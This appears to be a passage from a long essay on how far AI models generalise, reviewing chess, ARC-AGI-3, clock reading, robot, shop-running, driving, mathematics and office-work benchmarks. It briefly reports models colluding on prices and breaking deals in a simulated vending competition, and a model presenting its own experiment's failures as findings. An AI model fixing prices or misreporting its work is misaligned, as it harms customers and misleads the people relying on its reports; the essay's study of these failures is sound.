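| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | November 2026 | 2243 | 99.8% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | September 2026 | 1996 | 99.5% | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | November 2026 | 1867 | 98.2% | 11 |
| Maia-1900, an engine that imitates human players | – | 1816 | 100% | 262 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 99.6% | 118 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | December 2025 | 1072 | 99.7% | 62 |
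| GPT-5.5, highest effort | April 2026 | 501 | 96.8% | 55 |
| Random mover | – | 400 | 100% | 2,003 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 86.9% | 204 |

GPT-4 rates below the random mover because the random mover never makes an illegal move. Over a 40-move game, GPT-4's rate works out to about five attempted illegal moves, while GPT-6 Astra's works out to one every five games. The top ratings are imprecise. Gemini's could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449, and Fable's could be below Maia-1900's. ChessBenchLLM also predicts that models would do worse against people, who would find and exploit their repeated mistakes. Even so, the leading models no longer fit the finding in *ChessArena* (2026) that none of its 13 models could beat Maia-1100, an engine at the level of a human amateur.

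OpenAI designed GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to continue text, not to chat or reason at length, yet it played chess better than nearly every model of the next two years. It probably learned from written games, and later training for conversation may have damaged that skill in its successors. GPT-5.5 also rates far below the older GPT-5.2. Chess skill has therefore not risen steadily with general ability, and a good rating may depend heavily on how many games were in the training data.

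Positions that nobody has published are a better test of generalisation. For Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a program played the first six moves of each game at random and later picked out positions with a single best move. At publication in December 2025, the best model had solved fewer than 40% of the 100 puzzles. Five experienced players each tried 20 puzzles and solved between 40% and 75% of them. Their samples were slightly harder than the full set, so comparing these percentages understates the players' lead. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

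### Games whose rules the player has to discover

Players of the games in ARC-AGI-3 can't rely on written records as chess players can. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys and, in some games, click on a cell, but isn't told what these actions do or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid anything resembling an existing game.

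The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a model that completes only the first three at human speed scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking doesn't lower the score, since only moves in the game count.

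Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished it. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that an average person would. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among those who completed it, so people who gave up do not affect it.

The first language models tested made almost no progress in the games. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7%. The designers meant those first levels to be easy enough that random play would sometimes complete them.

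ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, to find out why they did so poorly. AI coding tools analyzed the recordings first, and a person checked their findings. The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but never worked out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it did not form a plan to copy the target pattern by turning the container and then dipping it.

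The models also mistook the games for ones they already knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing those games' rules. Sometimes they won a level while misunderstanding its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus 4.7 never recovered. This resembles a shortcut learned in training, except that the model picked it up within a single game.

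The scores then rose in a few months, as ARC Prize's results show.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The squared formula makes progress look more sudden than it is, because a model can go from 25% to 100% just by halving its number of moves. But this probably explains only a small part of the rise. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people, so most of the rise must come from understanding more games. With maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5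 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had already begun translating the games into algebra. Astra went further and invented a shorthand for each game. For example, it recorded a plan for moving two mechanisms as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

Harnesses account for another part of the rise. Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with the one that also preserved its hidden reasoning. At lower reasoning effort, its score fell as low as 17.5% with the standard harness but never below 96.7% with the other, even with effort set to "none". Preserving its earlier reasoning therefore helped Astra far more than having it reason longer about each move. GPT-6's score in the table matches the score with the second harness, and the other scores near 100% may come from similar setups.

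Companies have argued over which harness is fair. After Opus 5's result, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 could beat it with OpenAI's newest interface and two extra settings. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings that every customer can use but not harnesses built for the test. That seems reasonable, because a harness that wipes a model's reasoning after each move puts it at a disadvantage to human players, who remember what they were thinking a move ago.

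Researchers at Duke University studied three of the public games and then wrote a harness with particular games in mind. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize concluded from this that the models could perceive the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues the opposite, that results on the benchmark depend on perception rather than planning. Both could be right about different games, since a harness that lets a model analyse the grid with code also makes the grid easier to read.

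Even a perfect score would not show how much Astra generalised. ARC Prize keeps the test games private, but a developer could train a model on thousands of generated imitations. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering without being given it. The games are also predictable, with fixed rules and definite goals. The 99.9% run was also expensive, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished.

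The result also holds only for the best models. In October and November, Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%. Yet both got at least 89% on ARC Prize's original puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples.

### Clocks and eye charts

ARC-AGI-3 gives models each picture as a table of numbers. Photographs and drawings are harder to turn into text, and clock faces have been unexpectedly hard for models to read. In ClockBench, a model sees an analogue clock and must say whether it shows a valid time and, if so, what time it is. In follow-up questions, it must add some hours or turn a hand by a given angle.

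In the first round of tests on reading analogue clocks, people got 89.1% right and the best model got 13.3%, according to The Decoder. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL later ranked first with 39.4%. By April 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford's AI Index (reported in Agarwal, 2026, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*).

More reasoning did not help the earlier models, and may have hurt. The version of Qwen 3-VL that reasons at length scored 14.4%, while the version that answers directly scored 39.4%. GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8% and its high-effort version 11.1%. The difficulty was more likely in seeing where the clock hands pointed than in calculating the time from them, because longer reasoning should have helped with the calculation.

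*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* traces part of the problem to the length of the hour hand. Models read a dial almost perfectly when the pointer's tip reaches the labels, but their accuracy falls sharply when it stops short, as an hour hand does, and they have to extend its line to a numeral. The essay predicts the same failure with speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges. This fits the definition of brittleness well, because a person who can read the dial has little trouble with a shorter pointer.

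Some researchers now trust newer models to read clocks. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a November paper on generating pictures of clocks, uses GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a third reader called ItsAboutTime to check what time the pictures show. This suggests that the newer models no longer misread half of all clocks, but it is only weak evidence because a generated picture of a single clock may be easier to read than ClockBench's faces.

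Eye charts are a simpler test, in which the model reports which way each symbol points. In July, *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four companies' models on the same charts, each with 61 symbols.

| Model | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

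Longer reasoning raised Grok's score by more than 30 points and lowered GPT's slightly. The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect on Claude. Through its programming interface, Claude got 98.6% right with the full instructions and 50.1% with a shortened version. It can evidently read the symbols accurately, so poor vision alone does not explain its errors with the shorter prompt. A single accuracy figure for orientation reading would hide this difference, and the same caution applies to the clock scores.

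### A robot that passes the butter

A robot acts on what it sees, and its mistakes change where it ends up. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) had language models control a small wheeled robot in a real building. Andon Labs, which ran the test, chose a robot with no arms because it wanted to measure planning and common sense rather than dexterity. The model could drive, rotate, take photographs, send messages, or pick a point on a map for the robot's own software to navigate to.

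Six models attempted six tasks, five times each. For comparison, three people who had not seen the building's layout used a web page to steer the robot with the same controls as the models.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the exit and find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
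| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait for confirmation that someone has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of at most 4 metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Do a whole delivery, from kitchen to recipient and back | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score of the models across all the tasks, at 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. People averaged 95%.

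The failures had little in common. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly guessed that a grocery bag held the butter, then turned for a better look, overshot, turned too far back and gave up with the words "I'm lost!" Grok 4 announced a delivery and returned to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. On the long route, models repeatedly chose points straight towards the goal, regardless of walls. Sharrock and colleagues judged that Claude's 60% on that task came mostly from luck, because failed attempts happened to make the robot drift round the corner.

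Some mistakes were dangerous. Models tried to drive the robot down stairs until the researchers told them that it had wheels. After that, one model approached the stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove off the edge. As in the driving failures in earlier sections, the model had identified the hazard but controlled the robot too poorly to avoid it.

Each model attempted each task only five times, which is a small sample. The firmest finding is that none of the six models noticed the missing recipient, because all 30 attempts failed. If the models were equally good at it, the 3/n rule would put their success rate below 10%. The evidence is much weaker for Sharrock and colleagues' conclusion that further training in reasoning about the physical world had not helped. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained this way, succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (27%), compared with 12 of 30 (40%)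 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference could be chance, and the specialised model may have started from a smaller version of Gemini.

All six models date from 2025, and newer ones do better with robots. In the simulated humanoid tests of November 2026, navigation no longer held the models back. Anthropic has tried its models on balancing a pendulum, getting legged robots to walk, and picking things up with an arm. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints themselves, but they completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot or had simple tools for keeping track of directions.

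*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, argues that Fable and Astra are starting to overcome three traditional objections to letting a language model control a whole robot: it reacts too slowly, has poor spatial intelligence, and doesn't understand physical causes well enough. Anthropic's results support a narrower version of that claim, because the models succeeded when another program handled the fast movements.

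Models also struggled with exploration in the spring. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (2026) tested some of March's strongest models on building tasks that they could solve only by experimenting, and they did poorly. The same generation of models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which also rewards exploration, so the Princeton results may well be out of date too.

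### Running a shop

Running a shop requires consistent decisions over weeks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message.

Claudius, a language model running a shop, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes, a heavy novelty item. During what The Decoder calls an identity crisis, it promised to deliver orders in person wearing a blazer. It also struggled with discounts. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that discounts would end, but within days it was offering them again. No single discount would have ruined the shop, but the losses grew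 because a correction in one conversation did not reliably carry over to the next, and each customer could ask again.

In the second phase, Anthropic changed several things at once. AllMind's short summary, *Project Vend*, lists newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5), customer-management software, a view of the inventory, web search, and two more AI agents. One, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and the other designed merchandise. Anthropic also opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on.

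The shop became profitable partly through what The Decoder calls more bureaucracy. Customer records and an inventory store facts that a model would otherwise have to keep in its working text, so they probably reduced the kind of forgetting that led Claudius to bring back the discounts. But the models improved at the same time, so we can't tell from the profits which change mattered most. Claudius could still be manipulated and made legal errors. Its customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing it, which made the job harder in one way but more forgiving in another.

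Simulation makes comparisons fairer because every model can trade through the same year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of a test by Andon Labs, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each simulated year uses many millions of tokens, and the score is the average of five runs.

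There is no human baseline, but Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year. The leading models of late 2025 made much less.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a summer variant in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same street. The models could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That can't be compared with $63,000, because competition reduces everyone's profits.

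Even so, the shopkeeper Claudius failed because it was too obliging to customers and forgot its own policies. A year later, models could keep a business going for a simulated year, and the main worry was that they had tried to fix prices. Better memory would not solve that problem, because it concerns the models' conduct rather than their competence.

### Questions about driving

Waymo and others now build vision-language models into their self-driving cars, partly because a model trained on much of the internet may recognise a situation that no car has driven through. This only works if the model's answers depend on the camera images.

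In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on driving with a benchmark called DriveBench. It contains 19,200 images and 20,498 questions about perceiving objects, predicting what they will do, planning and explaining a decision. The researchers posed the questions in 17 settings. The models saw the normal image in one, a corrupted image in others, and only the text of the question in another.

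*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) summarises the finding that models often gave plausible answers even without the image. One reason is that in a multiple-choice set about the car's behaviour, "Going Straight" was the right answer about 78.6% of the time. A program that always chose it, ignoring the road, would get that score but be wrong every time the car did anything else. A vision-language model that had learned the same habit could look competent on average.

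This is a shortcut like the backgrounds in the bird pictures, but it affects the test as well as the model. Scoring each type of manoeuvre separately and averaging the results would expose it, because the program that always goes straight would get 100% on one type and zero on the rest. Some evaluations also used a GPT model to grade written answers, which can distort the scores if the grader isn't given clear criteria and context.

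A model that relies on what usually happens, rather than on the image, will usually be right on an ordinary road. It would fail in the rare situations that a developer had added it to handle, such as a closed lane or a flooded dip, where only the image can show that the usual answer is wrong.

DriveBench tests models with questions about recorded scenes, so it does not show how often that happens in a moving car. Its results also predate every model in this section's newest tests. A finished driving system combines the vision-language model with lidar, radar and other networks, so a wrong answer from one part might not affect the steering.

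Waymo's system already included a vision-language model in December 2025, yet its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring and autumn of 2026. These failures are harder to interpret because Waymo's explanations do not separate that model from the rest of the software. The model may have misread the cones, or it may have read them correctly but other software overrode its output, or the output came too late.

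A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres every second, so a model driving it could not pause for as long as Astra does between movements of a robot arm. A language model's skill at answering questions about a photograph therefore doesn't show that it can drive.

### Perception, memory, harness and reasoning

Models fail these tests for different reasons, and the most useful evidence about those reasons comes from changing one part of a system at a time.

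Errors in clock reading seem to come from perception, since longer reasoning left scores the same or worse and the length of a pointer affected them so much. When a model gives the same answers without the picture, this suggests a different perceptual failure, in which the model does not use an image it has. The eye chart results show the risk of blaming perception too quickly, because changing the prompt alone halved Claude's accuracy.

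The ARC-AGI-3 results make it possible to separate the effect of memory from other improvements. Under the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored below 1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The harness stayed the same, so that gain must come from the model, through better reasoning, better notes or training on similar games. Preserving Astra's hidden reasoning then added the remaining 37 points. Claudius's return to offering discounts was probably a memory failure too, but Anthropic changed the model and its tools together, so the effect of memory can't be separated in that case.

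In robot tests, the harness also determines how much of the task is left to the model. A language model that fails when it has to control each joint in a robot's leg may succeed when it can tell a trained controller to walk forward. A claim that language models can or cannot control robots is therefore incomplete without a description of the controls they were given.

In a failure of reasoning, the model has the relevant facts but does not draw the right conclusion from them. Opus 4.7 saw what each of two keys did but did not combine them. The robots in Butter-Bench arrived at an empty spot and never asked where the recipient had gone, although some of those attempts may have failed because the model misread the photograph.

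By December 2026 the best models had mastered ARC-AGI-3 and could play chess at the level of a strong club player. They could also steer a simulated robot around a room and run a shop at a profit, though a persuasive customer could still take advantage of them. In November they still could not load a washing machine. Clock-reading scores had risen about fourfold by April, to a little over half the human score.

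Models have time to think in the two games and the shop. ARC-AGI-3 does not penalize reasoning, the chess games have no clock, and a vending machine can go a few minutes without a decision. A falling robot or a car approaching cones has to react almost immediately. The rapid progress on unfamiliar games is good evidence that language models can now work out new rules when they have time and a reliable memory, but the games do not test whether they can do so in the second or two that a driver has.

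## Whether more data, simulation and new training methods widen the range

Developers have found remedies for many of the failures described in earlier sections, and some worked within months. A system may improve because it now generalises further, or only because its developers extended its training to include the task it used to fail. Both make the system more useful, but only better generalisation helps in conditions that its training still doesn't cover. Telling the two apart requires testing the improved system on cases that the remedy left out.

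### Remedies for cars

Training a system on a case it got wrong can fix that case, but it is less clear how much this helps with other cases. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small language model on school problems with one extra condition, it got worse at problems with two extra conditions. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again about three months after a repair meant to handle lane closures in general.

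Simulation lets a developer add cases before they happen. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial driving scenes as camera images and lidar measurements. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that creates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that the data collected on the road limit what traditional simulators can do, while the new one can simulate situations the fleet has never observed. Waymo gives a tornado and an elephant as examples. techyes' *Waymo world model simulation google deepmind genie 3* (2026) adds a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

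About ten weeks after that announcement, a Waymo car drove into flood water in San Antonio. The car's software may never have trained on simulated floods, so the incident does not prove that simulation fails. But a simulator only provides the scene, and training also requires a rule for scoring what the car does in it. If that rule scores stopping on a 40 mph road lower than driving slowly through water, more simulated floods will not teach the car to stop. A generator that learned from videos may also produce water that looks right but in which cars start to float at the wrong depth.

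The billions of miles that Waymo's software has driven in simulation can't be added to its real miles in the 3/n rule, because Waymo chose the distribution they come from. So far, the evidence that the new simulator makes the cars safer is Waymo's own description of it. Better evidence would come from training two versions of the software, one with the generated scenes and one without, and comparing them on recordings of real rare events that neither had seen.

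End-to-end driving, the single-network approach that Tesla and Wayve prefer, might also widen the range of conditions a car can handle, because the network can use details that no programmer thought to record. But it can also learn shortcuts, relying on details that matched the right action in training but don't elsewhere. It isn't yet possible to tell from crash statistics whether the approach works better, because Tesla publishes too little about its driverless mileage.

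Restricting where cars may go shrinks the operational design domain to fit inside the training domain, rather than widening the training domain. There is little need to study the effect, because a car that never uses freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. Like Waymo's response to the flood, though, the restriction doesn't train the software to handle new conditions.

### Scale and reinforcement learning on the ARC puzzles

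One of the longest series of before-and-after comparisons for language models comes from a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Making models larger did little to improve this skill. ARC Prize reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 87.5% at an estimated cost of $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than $12 per puzzle. By the autumn of 2026, even small models such as Haiku 5.5 scored at least 89%.

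OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, so the model had seen this kind of puzzle before, though not the test puzzles themselves. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used more complicated rules. Reasoning models at first scored only a few per cent on it, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. The new puzzles were harder for people too, but a drop that large suggests the models' skill was narrower than the earlier scores implied. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, at $15.72 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% two months later, at $13.62.

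Then ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games, and scores started again from below 1%. Scores dropped sharply with each new version, so part of the gain on each earlier version must have been specific to it. But they recovered faster each time, passing 80% five years after the first version was published, eleven months after the second and less than six months after the third. This could mean that the models have become better at learning new kinds of task, or that their developers have become quicker at adding such tasks to training.

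Models have improved just as quickly at other games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

Tools can also let a model do an unfamiliar task without widening what it has learned. A language model that makes mistakes when adding in base 9 can write a short program to do the sum, because its training covers programming well.

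### Problems with no published answer

A model might score high on a published test because it was trained on something very similar. Testing it on an unsolved problem mostly avoids this, because there is no solution to copy.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of solutions found by an early version of its Astra model to problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least ten years. OpenAI estimated that the tokens would have cost roughly $2,000 (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success, so the model's success rate is unknown.

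TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a later release on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and this time said how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made substantial progress on about 9% of the problems. Almost all the results came from one agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

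A 9% success rate is remarkable for open problems, but it depends on which problems OpenAI chose. *About FrontierMath*, from the research group Epoch AI, makes the general point that it is hard to tell how common such successes are among problems mathematicians care about. Epoch AI therefore keeps a fixed list of open problems to track future results.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled test of five AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations, collected from specialists in areas of physics from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert in the right specialty could typically do one in about a day or less. Each agent tried each problem once with web search and once without.

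| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. It failed one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved that problem either. Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but in each case the specialists found an error in their own solution and Astra was right.

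Web search made little difference, although many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. All the agents could run their own programs in both conditions, so the comparison shows the effect of web search, not of tools in general.

Some of the errors came from repeating a published result when the problem required adapting it. One problem was based on a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime but asked about four dimensions. Gemini and GLM found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra and Opus adapted them correctly. The problem resembles the altered tasks that Wu and colleagues gave to GPT-4, except that it alters a calculation from a research paper instead of a sum.

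The specialists had used AI tools to solve some of the problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that some answers leaked. But a leak would not easily explain how Astra got the right answer when the specialist's own solution was wrong.

Historical ciphers are another case. Carter Church, an engineer, gave Astra a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809, and it solved the cipher in six hours. The model had to transcribe the marks as well as break the code, because Church's only source was a blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September, as reported in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

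McCoy and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could rarely decode a simple shift cipher unless the shift was common. Nobody had published a full solution to the 1809 letter, so Astra could not have recalled the answer. Some of the old letters may have gone unsolved mainly because few people tried to solve them. Church said that historians have more important problems to work on, and that AI mostly contributes persistence.

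### What remains of the claim that models only interpolate

The mathematics results show that language models can do more than repeat answers they have already seen, either exactly or with small changes. This refutes one version of the claim, often made by critics, that the models only interpolate, meaning that they fill in gaps between training examples.

A weaker version of the claim is that models combine known techniques but never invent new ones. The physics results are compatible with this, because Chandra and colleagues deliberately collected problems that known techniques could solve. They add that AI agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The mathematics results are harder to reconcile with any serious limit, even if they count as interpolation. Specialists already knew the existing techniques but had made no progress in ten years on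 the problems in OpenAI's August release.

However, these results are little evidence of how well the same models would handle new kinds of input or action, such as controlling a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. Apart from the scan of Napoleon's letter, the models worked almost entirely with text, formulas or code, and they had hours to work. Even a completely new proof consists of mathematical writing, and models are trained on huge quantities of that.

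### Ordinary work at a research group

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. A colleague would have had to revise or reject every piece of work.

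In one task, the language model Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other language models. It limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about those models. Fable, another model, was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Both errors would be obvious to an experienced colleague, and the models had the knowledge needed to avoid them.

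In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

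This is strong evidence that benchmark scores overstate how well models do ordinary office work. The models' failure on every task is less striking because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, that Fable 5.1 could usually do on the first try. If researchers remove the tasks that models have mastered, models will fail most of the rest.

The models' weaknesses are also hard to explain only by how far a task is from text. Planning a research project and drafting a short article are text tasks, much closer to a language model's original training than moving a character around a grid. But in late 2026 the best models had mastered the grid games and wrote research plans that Epoch would have sent back.

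### Whether cheap checking is the dividing line

One explanation is that models now do well where a computer can check answers easily and reliably, even if the task has little to do with text. Schneier (2026) makes the related point in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that AI is good at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing.

An automatic checker helps during reinforcement learning because it can score millions of attempts. It also helps when the model is in use, because the model can make many attempts and keep one that passes. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of being right and the checker is perfect, the model will find a right answer 63% of the time with 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63) and 95% of the time with 300.

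Generating many attempts and keeping the ones a checker accepts works only if the checker is very reliable. If 100 out of 10,000 attempts are right, a checker that accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones will accept 495 wrong answers, and only 17% of the answers it accepts will be right. A model that rates its own output above better human work makes the same kind of mistake, so asking it to grade its own research plans would not help much.

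The results on ciphers fit this explanation well. A wrong key turns a long message into gibberish, so a readable result is nearly always right, but a short message may have several readable solutions. A code that replaces each letter with another has 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. Because English is predictable, each letter of the message rules out all but about one key in nine, which is 3.2 bits of information. By Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy, a message therefore needs about 88/3.2, or 28, letters before only one key is likely to give sensible English. The 1809 letter ran to two dozen lines. The solution that Schneier described was for a two-line cipher about 370 years old, and one of his readers linked to a refutation of it.

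Mathematics fits this pattern too, but only since models learned to write proofs that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* notes that judging ordinary mathematical papers takes a lot of work and that even people make mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI published *Our First Proof submissions*, its attempts at ten research problems, and said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August Astra was turning its own arguments into formal proofs. So models can sometimes make their own work easier to check.

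The weaknesses physicists describe are in work that is hard to check. Chandra and colleagues say that agents have poor taste in choosing problems and are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. They base this on experience and have not measured it.

A much larger experiment found something similar. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. The agents reliably found errors when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. A program can test whether a reported number matches the data, but not whether an idea is worth pursuing. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was rigorous but still needed human guidance.

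The cost of checking matters as well as its reliability. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in a paper the models had never seen. Success was easy to measure, since a better method produces a better model, but each test required expensive computing. After spending thousands of dollars on computing, the models achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement. The experiment covered only one human invention, which may have been unusually good.

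Several other results fit less well with the idea that models improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check. Clock reading is one of the easiest, because a program can draw a clock for any time it is given, so the correct answer is available from the start. Yet by April 2026 GPT-5.4 still misread about half of the clocks in ClockBench. A simulator can also check whether laundry is in a washing machine, but no model had put any there by November. Perhaps developers had not yet trained models much on either task. If so, the idea would hold only in a weaker form, in which easy checking makes fast progress possible but doesn't predict where it has happened.

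Models have also improved at work that only people can judge. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. The best success rate is still low, but it rose considerably in nine months, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*.

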